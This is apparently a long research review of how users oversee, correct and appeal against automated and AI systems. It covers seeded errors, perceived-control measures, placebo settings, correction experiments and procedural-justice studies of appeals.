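A fall in how often users override a tool can mean that the tool has improved or that users have given up correcting it. Suppose users override 10% of a pricing tool's suggestions in January and 2% in June. Experts can grade a random sample of suggestions from each month without seeing what users did with them. If the error rate fell from 12% to 3%, users probably had less to correct. If it stayed at 12%, they have largely stopped correcting the tool. Accuracy figures based on user behaviour can't separate the two explanations, because if every accepted price counts as correct, the tool will appear to improve as people give up. The experts should also check which suggestions users overrode, since some overrides replace a good price with a bad one. The comparison cannot show whether users stopped checking the suggestions or still notice errors but no longer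 correct them.

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that researchers or developers place in a system's output to test whether users catch it. The largest body of data comes from airports, where security equipment sometimes projects a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener presses the alarm button. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the projected items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

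Measuring one person this way takes a lot of seeded errors. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them, as opposed to chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed at least a tenth of them. With *k* times as many images, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of

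*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the original reliability. Getting from 0.7 to 0.8, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend when a score has consequences for the person, would take about 170 images, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390. The airport added a threat to 2.9% of bags. A chatbot user who reads 20 answers a day would, at that rate, need nearly six months to see 100 seeded errors. Developers can measure a whole group much faster. One seeded error shown to each of 1,000 users gives the group's catch rate to within about 3 percentage points.

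Airport screening mostly tests whether people look and notice. Pressing the button is part of the job, takes a moment and brings immediate feedback, so a belief that reporting is futile would hardly affect it. That belief could matter more to an office worker who has to fill in a form to report a wrong price. Seeding can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because people are better at finding things that turn up more often, which is partly why airports seed threats. Seeded errors may also not resemble real ones. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic.

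The safety risk of a seeded error depends on what happens when a user misses it. A projected gun is only an image, and a screener who spots it has to examine the bag again without the image. A false dose in a patient's record could kill someone, so the software would have to remove it before anybody used the record, whether or not the doctor had noticed it. With an AI agent, the developer would have to block a seeded command from running even if the user approved it.

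Trust is harder to protect. A user who spends ten minutes reporting an invented error may reasonably feel that the company has wasted her time, and may dismiss the next real error as another test. If nobody tells her the error was seeded, she may also conclude that her report had no effect, and the test will have created the belief it was supposed to detect, that reporting is futile. Announcing tests is more honest, and the airport's screeners knew about theirs, but people who expect tests may check more carefully than usual. Where the stakes are high, it is probably better to have experts find real errors afterwards and look up whether users had caught them, though this is slower and costs more.

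**Viewing time and eye tracking.** Short viewing times are more informative than long ones. Somebody who approves 40 lines of code half a second after they appear cannot have read them, but if the code stays open for five minutes, the person may be doing something else. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they did not. They must have spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so the difference does not show that slower checking catches more.

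Their eye-tracking data were less useful. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they caught the defect than when they missed it. But among the 16 participants who caught one defect and missed another, their eyes settled on more points per minute when they caught it. Counting checks can also be misleading. Participants made extra checks in 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, while the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They had seen their first-round results between rounds, and their later checks were better targeted.

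Interviewing users soon after a task can distinguish errors they missed from errors they noticed but let pass, which only they can report. A question like "Did you see that the date was wrong?" encourages people to say yes, so it helps to ask first what problems they remember, and then to show them a list that mixes real errors with invented ones. Asking people how confident they are is much less useful. In 34 of the 43 tasks in which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants failed to fix the silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. People who generally gave high ratings did not check more than those who gave low ones.

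Interviews may also reveal why somebody stopped checking. One regular AI user interviewed by the same researchers reported knowing about the lapses and called them "more of a discipline problem". Others realised they had lapsed only when something went visibly wrong. Such accounts are still scarce for ordinary chatbot use, and *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that researchers know little about why and how everyday users check results.

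The most direct test of Yocco's hypothesis would record what users do after a company ignores or honours one of their reports. Researchers would need each person's catch rate before and after, since the number of reports also depends on how many errors that person meets. A simple comparison could still mislead, because companies are more likely to act on clear, well-documented reports, and people who write those may be more persistent anyway. A more convincing study would compare reports of similar quality that got different treatment for an unrelated reason, such as a backlog in one week.

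Timing also matters in these comparisons. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but a single measurement taken just after a failure could make users look much more engaged than they normally are.

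### Measuring perceived control

None of these measures shows whether users *feel* in control. Researchers usually ask them, and the answer depends on what they ask about. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* asked what made people feel most and least "in control" of how they spent their time in the app. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) used the Sense of Agency Scale, an 11-item questionnaire about control over one's own actions. Their 20 participants scored 4.56 on average with TikTok's normal feed and 5.25 when they had to press play for each video. These scores reflect control over one's own use, so they could rise even if no one believed that TikTok would respond to a complaint.

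Researchers studying oversight need to ask about a particular action and its result. They might ask users how confident they are that they could describe an error clearly and, separately, how many out of 10 reports like theirs would lead to a change. The first question measures users' belief in their own competence, and the second measures how futile they think reporting is. Researchers can also compare answers to the second question with the company's records. If users say 1 in 10 but the records show 4 in 10, users are underestimating how often reports lead to a change.

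Psychologists have older scales for more general beliefs. *Locus of control* is how far people think outcomes depend on their own actions rather than on luck or other people. Julian Rotter's 1966 scale measures it by asking people to choose between pairs of statements about life in general. *Self-efficacy* is a person's belief that they can carry out a given action. Some questionnaires measure it in general, but Albert Bandura, who introduced the idea, recommended writing questions for the specific task. General scales can help predict who will persist, as they did with Hiroto's students and the useless button. They are less suited to showing how an AI system has affected its users, because a few ignored bug reports are unlikely to change someone's general beliefs.

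Researchers use *intentional binding* to study people's sense of control without asking them about it. In experiments that Patrick Haggard and co-workers published in 2002, people pressed a key, heard a tone a quarter of a second later, and used a clock on the screen to say when each had happened. They judged the press to be later than it was and the tone earlier, so the interval seemed shorter. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made the finger move involuntarily, the effect reversed. Many researchers have since used the apparent shortening as a measure of the sense of agency.

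Others doubt that binding measures agency. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that intervals also seemed shorter when a machine caused the outcome, and argued that people perceive a cause and its effect as closer together whether or not anyone intended the effect. John Dewey and Günther Knoblich found in 2014 that binding did not correlate with people's own ratings of agency. Binding may still reflect a feeling that people cannot easily report, but a researcher who finds more of it with one interface than another cannot be sure that users feel more in control of the first.

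Intentional binding is also poorly suited to AI systems. Monge Roffarello and De Luca point out that a social media feed has few separate actions with separate effects, so they asked people to guess how long they had been scrolling. Participants overestimated by about 271 seconds with the normal feed and 200 when they had to press play. The guesses varied widely, and people absorbed in an activity usually *underestimate* the time, so it is unclear what the overestimates indicate about control. Intentional binding doesn't help with someone waiting to hear about a bug report either, because it concerns intervals of about a second and a reply may take weeks.

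### Showing that felt control causes engagement

If a survey finds that users who feel in control of a chatbot report more errors, the feeling may have led them to report. But people who report more errors also have more chances to see a report succeed, so reporting may have produced the feeling. Expertise could also produce both. A survey that followed the same people for a year would give better evidence if their sense of control changed before their reporting did, but something else, such as a new job, might still have caused both changes.

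Random assignment deals with this, provided that real control stays the same. Hiroto did something similar when he varied only what students believed about the knob. An AI version might use a pricing tool in which every correction persists. All users first correct one error during training, so that nobody's exposure depends on how active they already are. A random half then see where their correction changed later prices, while the rest see a message of the same length about something else. A week later, everyone rates the chance that their next correction will persist, and over the following month experts compare users' corrections with the tool's real errors. The analysis has to include everyone in each half, even those who ignored the message, because the people who read it are probably more engaged.

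If the first half caught more errors, the message caused the difference. That alone would not show that *felt control* was responsible, since the message also reminds people that they can correct prices. To separate the two, a third group could get the reminder without the result. Monge Roffarello and De Luca had a similar problem. Pressing play for each video also added effort, so they could not say whether control or effort had changed people's ratings.

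Researchers could also vary real control by adding groups in which corrections persist for some users and not for others. They could then see whether people respond to the change itself or only to being told about it. This is harder to justify outside a laboratory, because some people would have to work with a tool that discards their corrections. If each user met only one error, the experiment would need about 160 users in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 12% to 24%. Researchers should also count unnecessary corrections, in case people who feel more in control change more prices, including ones that were right.

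## Experiments with settings and corrections that work, or only seem to

Several experiments have given people a setting or a way to correct a system, and compared versions that worked with versions that only seemed to. They separate real from felt control much better than surveys do, but they provide less evidence about oversight, because researchers mostly asked people how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the system or whether they would use it, and rarely counted the errors people caught or missed. Most sessions also lasted less than an hour, which is probably too short for people to conclude that correcting a system is futile.

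### Feed settings that do nothing

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a Twitter feed with a slider marked "Popularity". The slider either filtered the posts by popularity or shuffled them at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. The random slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale.

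The interviews in the same project may matter more for oversight. When the posts didn't match the setting, people readily found reasons why they did, and often blamed themselves. Someone who thinks she has set a slider wrongly has no reason to tell the company that it is broken, even though she isn't discouraged in the way Yocco's employees were and might well say in a survey that she feels in control.

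A team that included Vaccaro retested the effect on satisfaction and found it much smaller. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) showed 762 American adults a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. They randomly gave each person a working popularity slider, a slider that shuffled the posts, a button that swapped the first two threads, or no setting. Some people without a setting saw the posts in random order, and the rest saw the newest first. Everyone then rated their satisfaction with the feed and how much control they had felt.

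The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, with a 96% probability that it was below 0.45. It was between the group with a working slider and the group with a shuffled feed and no setting, so it wasn't a placebo effect.

Low use may be part of the explanation, since only about 30% of the people who had a setting used it. If the whole difference of 0.13 points came from the 32% who used the working slider, their satisfaction rose by about 0.4 points (0.13 / 0.32). The upper limit of 0.45 would likewise allow a rise of 1.4 points among them, so low use might explain the whole discrepancy with the 2018 result. Low use explains less of the discrepancy in the follow-up experiments, in which 123 Twitter users browsed their own feeds. They used the working slider in 64% of the sessions where they had it, and the upper limit on its effect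 was 0.43 points, or about 0.7 among those who used it.

Hsu and colleagues suggest another reason for the discrepancy. The 2018 feed showed only 10 posts at a time, and moving the slider brought up different ones, whereas their own feed scrolled endlessly. If they are right, the random slider of 2018 was not a pure placebo, because it gave people more posts to read.

The experiment also tested four explanations of why a useless setting might please people.

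| Possible explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the setting to improve the feed | Those who use it feel more in control, and so more satisfied | Small increases, in line with the prediction |
| Clicking is satisfying in itself | The button that swaps two threads raises satisfaction | No practical difference |
| People like having the option | Those who leave the slider alone are also more satisfied | No increase in satisfaction |
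| Shuffled posts are more varied | A shuffled feed with no setting is more satisfying | No practical difference |

The results supported only the explanation based on expectations. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, about as much as using the working slider did. Each post showed its number of likes, so people could have noticed that the placebo wasn't sorting by popularity, but perhaps few compared likes in 60 seconds.

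This evidence is still weaker than it looks, because the researchers assigned the sliders at random but people chose whether to use them. Someone who generally trusts settings may be more likely both to move a slider and to feel in control afterwards. The analysis adjusted for some such differences, such as how far people thought they controlled events in their lives. It did not adjust for expectations, which the researchers chose not to measure because asking about them can change them.

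In the follow-up experiments, people who had a slider and didn't use it felt more in control than people without one, but they didn't enjoy the feed more. Hsu and colleagues think those who didn't use the slider may have meant by feeling in control that they could change the feed, while those who used it may have meant that they had changed it. A single question about feeling "in control" would mix up these two beliefs, and only the second is relevant to whether the next correction seems worthwhile.

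Research on choice also suggests that a feeling of control is harder to create from nothing than psychologists had assumed. Earlier studies had reported that people feel more likely to win with a lottery ticket they picked themselves, although every ticket has the same chance. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected to find the same, but in the 17 experiments of *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, with 10,825 participants, choosing rarely made people more confident unless it improved their chances. In the exceptions, some participants had already believed that the options differed, and their choice reflected that belief. A chatbot button that has no effect may therefore do little to increase the sense of control of users who expect nothing of it, the group a company would most want to win back.

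Expectations may also fade once people use a system. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), 28 people did a pointing task with and without a sham AI that was supposed to help them. They expected to do better with it, and most later said they had noticed it helping, but their ratings after the task were no better than without it. By contrast, in an older experiment that Hsu and colleagues cite, people judged an "emotion meter" for their writing to be accurate although its readings were random. People can tell whether they have hit a target, but they have no independent way to check how emotional a paragraph is. Most outputs of a chatbot or a credit model are closer to the emotion meter's readings, because users can't easily check them either.

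Low expectations might also lead people to think a working setting has failed. Hsu and colleagues call this a possible "nocebo" effect, after the medical term for harm caused by expecting harm, but they didn't test it. They point to people who believe they still see personalised advertisements after switching them off. Similarly, an employee might keep ignoring an override button after someone has repaired it.

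### Adjusting an algorithm's forecast

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still forecasts better than they do. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey call this *algorithm aversion*. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they tested whether a little control would reduce it. Participants predicted how well students had done on a standardised test, using either a statistical model or their own judgement, and earned more for accurate predictions. About a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentile points. In a further experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered.

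Here people had real but limited control, and the outcome was a decision with money at stake, which is better evidence than a satisfaction rating. People who could adjust the model also predicted more accurately, because more of them used it and its predictions were better than their own.

However, the experiment measured willingness to use the algorithm, which can conflict with oversight. Suppose the model puts a student at the 40th percentile and a participant has good reason to think she was at the 75th. He can only move the forecast to the 50th. Being able to adjust it has made him willing to rely on the model, but he still can't correct its worst errors. Since people seem content with very little room for adjustment, an employer could get staff to adopt a pricing tool by letting them change each price by 2%, but their overrides wouldn't show which prices were wrong by half.

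### Correcting a system's mistakes

Correcting a system may well be less satisfying than adjusting a slider, because people have to look closely at what the system got wrong. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Alison Smith-Renner and colleagues ran two experiments with text classifiers, one of lower quality than the other. They varied whether people saw explanations of the classifier's predictions and whether they could give feedback. With the poorer classifier, people found explanations frustrating if they could not respond. With the better one, the results suggested that designers should not ask for detailed feedback without giving an explanation. The experiments measured perceptions, such as frustration, but not how long people would keep making corrections.

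They found that participants expected the classifier to correct itself whether or not they had given it feedback. This complicates the idea that people correct a system because they think it will learn from them. Users who assume that a system will improve anyway have less reason to spend time correcting it, and they could stop even if they don't feel powerless.

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people correct a system without telling them that it would not use their corrections. In the first of three experiments, 107 online workers reviewed 90 images in which software had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some workers only marked each image as right or wrong, while others also fixed the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told some people in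 each group that the system would update itself from their feedback after every 30 images, and made them wait 45 seconds for each supposed update. They told the rest that researchers would use the responses for quality control. Everybody saw the same boxes, and the system was right on 80% of the images throughout.

People who were told that the system was learning tended to believe it, but not strongly. When asked whether it correctly used their feedback, they gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7. This belief did not significantly affect their trust in the system, how accurate they thought it was, or whether they thought it had changed. The result is weak evidence against the hypothesis that feeling in control keeps people engaged, because the experiment measured opinions of the system, not engagement, and the difference in belief between the groups may have been small.

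The effect of correcting was also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, people who corrected objective errors trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. In the results, neither difference is statistically significant, though the accuracy one is borderline. The only significant difference was that people who redrew the boxes judged the system's change over time more negatively than people who just marked the system right or wrong.

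An earlier experiment by the same researchers, published in 2020, provides stronger support. People who corrected the face detector trusted it less and underestimated its accuracy, whether the system improved, stayed the same or got worse during the session. The researchers think that fixing mistakes makes them more memorable. If so, people who correct a product could think less of it even if the developer acts on every correction.

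The 2026 experiment is not an independent check on that result, because it reuses two groups from it, the people who redrew boxes and thought the system was learning and the people who only marked images and did not think so. Honeycutt and colleagues recruited the other two groups later. This has little effect on the overall comparison between redrawing and marking, since each side contains one older group and one newer one. But it is a serious problem for the main question here, whether correcting a system affects people differently when they believe it is learning. Any such difference could not be told apart from a difference between the people recruited for the 2020 study and those recruited afterwards.

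In the other two experiments, people reviewed passages that a classifier had assigned to either a history or a computer science textbook, and saw the five words that had most influenced each decision. One group gave no feedback that would change the system. A second group corrected the subject and rated the words, and a third did the same but also chose a better list of words. The researchers consider the choice of words partly a matter of opinion, unlike the position of a face.

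| | Faces in images | Textbook passages |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 144 in one experiment, 94 in the other |
| Outputs each person reviewed | 90 | 45 |
| True accuracy | 80% throughout | 80% throughout |
| Effect of the type of feedback on trust | Not significant | Not significant in either |
| Effect of the type of feedback on perceived accuracy | Not significant, but borderline | Not significant in either |
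| Perceived accuracy over the session | Fell | Rose in both |

Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that correcting objective errors harms people's opinion of a system while feedback on subjective matters does not, but the evidence for that contrast is thin. The only rating that differed significantly with the images, perceived change in the system, is missing from the results for the passages. On the two ratings common to all three experiments, the type of feedback never made a significant difference. The trend over the session clearly differed between the images and the passages, but with the passages it was the same for people who gave no feedback as for those who gave a lot, so something about the task probably caused the difference. It may have been subjectivity, but the passages also came with words that explained each decision, while the boxes on the images came with no explanation.

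In a smaller experiment, *Trust and Perceived Control in Burnout Support Chatbots*, Degachi, Al Owayyed and Tielman (2023) tried to change people's sense of control over a chatbot. Students and recent graduates talked to a chatbot that suggested three goals for dealing with burnout, of which only the middle one was relevant to the person. One group could correct a goal, while the other could only accept or reject it. Nobody's feedback had any effect, because the chatbot took its goals from a questionnaire and only appeared to learn them from the conversation.

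Being able to correct goals did not measurably increase people's sense of control. The Bayes factor was 0.985, meaning the results were about equally likely whether or not correcting goals increased felt control. The comparison included only 23 people, and the chatbot often misunderstood what people said, which may have affected their sense of control far more than a correction button could. Among all participants, those who felt more in control tended to think the chatbot more benevolent (a correlation of 0.45), but either feeling could have produced the other. Of the 25 people who gave an opinion, 52% thought the chatbot's suggestions had improved during the conversation.

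In both projects people corrected systems that did not change in response, and many came away believing that their corrections had worked. Yocco's employees noticed at once, because they saw the same price again after overriding it. The workers in the face experiment never saw the same image twice, so they had nothing to compare. When people do notice, being able to give feedback may be worse than having no way to give it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite work by Simone Stumpf and others in which users who felt that their feedback brought no meaningful change became more frustrated than they would have been without the option.

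### More control and less caution

Feeling more in control can make people less careful. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein asked students for personal information for a profile on a new university website. They told some students that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a randomly chosen half. Random selection halved the chance that strangers would read a student's answers, but it also took away the student's control over whether they were published. Students in this group revealed less. In another experiment, people with more detailed control over the release of their answers revealed more.

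The researchers measured behaviour by counting what people disclosed. They thought people were misled because they could control the release of their information but not what others did with it afterwards, which is where most of the risk lies. A privacy setting could therefore leave its users more exposed than having no setting at all.

The experiment involved no AI, and disclosing a secret is different from failing to check an AI system. Honeycutt and colleagues describe some related evidence from a study by Denis Parra and Peter Brusilovsky of a system that recommended academic articles. People who could adjust how the system weighted different sources of recommendations found the same recommendations more relevant, and they tended to accept recommendations right after making an adjustment. They may simply have found what they wanted. But if adjusting a system makes people less critical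 of unchanged output, they will also accept more of its mistakes.

An undo button for an AI agent's edits could leave more harmful edits in place if it leads users to review fewer edits beforehand. Suppose an agent makes 20 harmful edits a month, and a user who reviews 80% of its edits stops 16 of them, leaving 4. If she kept reviewing at that rate and used an undo button to reverse half of the rest, only 2 would remain. But if the button reassured her and she reviewed only 50% of the edits, she would stop 10 harmful ones and undo 5 of the other 10, leaving 5, one more than without the button. Whether users relax this much is unknown. A test of any feature that gives users more control should therefore measure how carefully they check before harm occurs, as well as how often they use the feature.

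### Why the results differ

The purpose of the control probably matters a good deal. People who adjust a forecast or tune a recommender get something closer to what they want, while people who redraw boxes around faces do unpaid or poorly paid work on somebody else's software and are reminded with each box that the software is bad. Honeycutt and colleagues think this explains much of the conflict between studies. They also cite several studies in which people engaged less with more elaborate controls because these took more mental effort. A doctor who corrects a machine-written note is in both positions, because the patient needs a correct record and the company gets a free correction. She might edit notes for years without ever pressing the button that sends her edits to the developer.

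Results also depend on whether people can see what their action did. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked to AI assistants that were more or less reliable. When the researchers told them after each conversation how it had turned out, they came to rely more on the assistants with better records. In a second experiment, the researchers did not tell the 144 students who took part how the conversations had turned out. The students' reliance did not change systematically from one conversation to the next, though there were signs that they could sometimes tell good advice from bad. The experiment was about whether to believe an assistant, not whether to correct it. But if people can't learn from experience alone that an assistant is usually wrong, they may also need more than experience to learn that it is ignoring them, or that it has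 stopped doing so.

A company that hides how feedback affects its AI system can delay users' discovery that their feedback changes nothing. But it also keeps users from finding out when their corrections do work, and the 2016 theory of helplessness suggests that this discovery is what makes people persist.

Some of the disagreement comes from the outcome measures, since satisfaction, trust and felt control don't move together. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of 153 chatbot users, satisfaction averaged 4.22 and perceived control 3.33 on the same scale. The correlation between them was 0.32, so they share about a tenth of their variation (0.32² ≈ 0.10). In Monge Roffarello and De Luca's experiment with TikTok, having to press play for each video increased people's sense of control the most, but people liked a feed divided into pages best. Researchers who measure only satisfaction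 may therefore miss a change in felt control, or infer one that did not happen.

### What a single session cannot show about giving up

In the earlier example of ignored reports, the user became indifferent after three and stopped after four. These three experiments could not show people giving up in this way. Degachi and colleagues' chatbot made only two irrelevant suggestions. Honeycutt and colleagues' face detector made about 18 errors in 90 images, which might be enough to discourage most people, but participants had to respond to every image and could not stop correcting without leaving the study. Hsu and colleagues let people ignore the slider, and about 70% did, but leaving a slider alone for 60 seconds is not the same as giving up on it.

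Excluding participants makes disengagement even harder to observe. Honeycutt and colleagues removed anyone who correctly judged fewer than 75% of the correct outputs or fewer than 75% of the errors, which excluded 19 of the 364 people in the three experiments. This is a sensible way to screen out careless online workers, but it would also remove a participant who had decided that correcting was pointless and started clicking at random. In the burnout study, 109 people signed up, but the analysis covers only the 35 who submitted the questionnaire. Some of the other 74 may have quit because the chatbot kept misunderstanding them, which would make them the most relevant people in the study.

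Short experiments could also get the direction of the effect wrong. A 20-minute session could capture the extra effort that Wortman and Brehm described but end before the passivity sets in. And people who do a task for a flat fee or course credit have a reason to finish it that ordinary users of a free chatbot don't.

Chatbots would make a better test than face detectors, because users can see when a mistake they have corrected comes back a few replies later. But researchers would have to make sure that everyone knew how to correct the chatbot. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of people who used chatbots and coding assistants, inexperienced users often gave up on feedback, and several said they had not known they could give any. The feedback people did give mostly concerned the latest reply and had little lasting effect. In an experiment, users who did not know they could give feedback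 would look just like users who had learned from using the chatbot that feedback was useless.

Researchers could adapt the pricing-tool experiment outlined earlier to a chatbot and leave people free to stop correcting it. Halfway through, they would fix the version that had ignored corrections and see who started correcting it again. Experiments lasting several weeks are feasible. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026) reports a five-week field experiment on how more than 3,000 American Facebook users choose which news pages to follow, and found that they were largely passive about this choice.

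## Experiments on appeals and on having a say

Users can move a slider or redraw a box to change an output themselves, but when they appeal, they have to ask somebody else to change it, and that person may refuse. Social psychologists have studied how people react to this since the 1970s, mostly in experiments where people made the decisions, and two of their findings seem to contradict each other. People often think a decision is fairer if they were able to speak, even when it was too late to change anything. But people who speak up and see no change can end up more dissatisfied than people who were never asked.

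### A say in the procedure and a say in the result

John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied legal disputes in the 1970s, found that people thought a procedure was fair when it gave them *process control*. Colquitt (2012) summarizes this in *Organizational Justice* as being able to voice their concerns to try to influence the outcome. *Decision control* is a say in the result itself. In arbitration, the two sides argue their case and a third person decides, so the sides have only process control. In mediation, they have both kinds of control, because there is no settlement until they agree to one.

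Most appeals against AI decisions offer only process control, and often little of it. A user who presses a "request review" button can object but can't explain why. The Oversight Board, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, wants social media companies to let users give written reasons when they appeal the disabling of their accounts. That would add process control, though the company would still decide. People who use AI agents often have more decision control, because they can refuse an action.

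Thibaut and Walker thought that people want to speak mainly because it might get them a better result. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people also value speaking when it can't change the result. Some participants could give their opinion before the experimenter set them a goal for a task, some only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still judged it fairer than those who couldn't give an opinion. Feeling in control accounted for only some of the benefit of speaking.

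So people seem to value both having influence and being heard. A company could exploit this by accepting appeals and ignoring them, much as it might offer a placebo setting, though it is unclear whether that would work for long.

### When speaking makes things worse

In Robert Folger's experiment, *Distributive and procedural justice* (1977), workers received less than their fair share of the pay. Only some had a say in how the money was divided, and each worker's pay either stayed low or gradually improved. When pay stayed low, the workers with a say felt more unfairly treated than those without one, which psychologists call the *frustration effect*.

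The two experiments differ in several ways, so it is hard to be sure what reversed the result. Repetition is a plausible explanation. Lind's participants spoke once about one goal, whereas Folger's workers could see that their pay was still low after they had spoken. Yocco's employees, whose overrides never last, are much more like Folger's workers.

Tom Tyler reported in 1987, from a study of people's dealings with the police and courts, that having a say without influence made a procedure seem fairer only if people believed the authority had considered their views. Lind's participants had an experimenter in front of them, but someone who types an appeal into a web form can't see whether anyone is listening, and she may reasonably doubt it if software handles the appeal. A chatbot might thank her for her feedback and apologise, which could make her feel heard even though nobody at the company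 reads what she wrote, but none of these experiments tested that.

Folger and colleagues found in 1979 that the benefit of having a say could disappear when people learned that a peer also considered the outcome unfair. Social media users are often in this position, because they can read hundreds of complaints from others who lost their appeals.

In a later article about performance appraisals at work, Folger suggested that people may judge a procedure by the outcome it usually produces. If so, an appeals process might look fair to a new user but unfair to one who has seen it reject nearly every appeal. He also pointed out that an improper procedure can make people imagine the better result they might have got from a proper one. This may help explain the frustration effect. Someone who learns that nobody read her appeal can easily imagine that a careful reader would have granted it, while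 someone who never had a chance to appeal has less reason to imagine a better result.

The answer also depends on what researchers ask. According to *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996), people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the outcome was fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on whether the procedure was fair. A benefit claimant could therefore think the appeals office is decent and still be angry that she lost. It isn't obvious which feeling determines whether she appeals next time.

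The earlier calculation about ignored reports can include both findings. If *v* is what having one's say is worth in itself, a user appeals when

*p* × *B* + *v* > *C*

As before, *p* is her estimate of the chance of success, which falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on with each ignored appeal. *B* is the benefit of success (10 minutes), and *C* is the time an appeal takes (2 minutes).

| What having a say is worth to her | Lowest chance at which appealing pays | When she stops |
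|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1/10 | After 9 ignored appeals |
| Nothing | 1/5 | After 4 |
| Minus 1 minute, because being ignored is annoying | 3/10 | After 2 |

If having her say were worth 2 minutes or more, she would never stop appealing, even if she thought her appeals were hopeless. In practice, *v* probably changes. It may be positive the first time and negative by the fifth, so a user who was glad to be asked at first could give up sooner than this table suggests. The experiments don't give values for *v* because they measured how fair or satisfying people found a procedure, not how much effort they would spend on it.

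### Appealing against a moderation decision

Lind's result suggests that even a weak form of appeal should make an automated decision seem fairer. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested this in a large online experiment with simulated decisions by a social media platform. They compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy participants found the decision and how much control they felt. None of the appeal designs improved any of these perceptions, which surprised the researchers.

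The quotation in the title expresses a futility belief. If many participants already felt that way about Facebook, a new appeal form would have given them little reason to feel in control, and Tyler's condition, that people believe someone considers their views, would not have been met. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it because it didn't vary what participants believed. A follow-up could tell a random half of the participants that reviewers reverse 40% of decisions, and tell the other half that they reverse 1%. If futility beliefs were the problem, the appeals should help the first group more.

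Participants' written appeals suggest another explanation. In them, participants objected to the decision, the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. An ordinary appeal can restore a post or an account, but it can't settle whether software should make these decisions, so someone with that complaint could win an appeal and still think the system unfair.

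*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Native American users were affected by Facebook's requirement that people use their real names. Facebook's software kept suspending users with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes, and many appealed. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the automated system stayed the same, and Facebook changed its process only after the community went to the press. His appeal gave him actual control over his own account but not over the rule. A successful appeal like this could still discourage someone who wants to protect other users.

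*Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020), a dissertation that brings this research together, presents the appeals result alongside the one on placebo settings. A useless slider seemed to please people more than a chance to appeal. This may be because a slider changes the feed at once, while an appeal only offers the possibility of a change later, but the experiments also measured different things. Hsu and colleagues' retest has since made the contrast less striking.

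### Whether it matters that nothing was at stake

Nobody in the appeals experiment lost a real account or could get one back. An artist whose income depends on selling her work through Instagram might feel very differently about an appeal form.

People who appeal in real life are also unusual. According to TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide for content moderation staff, they usually sincerely believe they did nothing wrong and care enough about the decision to appeal it. An experiment that assigns people to an appeal includes many who would never appeal on their own. Suppose one participant in ten would appeal in real life, and having the option raises that person's fairness rating by one point on a 7-point scale. If nobody else's rating changes, the average rises by only 0.1 points, which would be easy to miss.

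However, the lack of a stake cannot be the whole explanation, because a similar experiment found an effect. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 people an imaginary loan decision made by an algorithm. They varied whether the decision came with an explanation, had human oversight and could be contested by the applicant. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, although nobody was really applying for a loan. Human oversight had no detectable effect. People may expect a bank to take an appeal seriously but not expect this of Facebook, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

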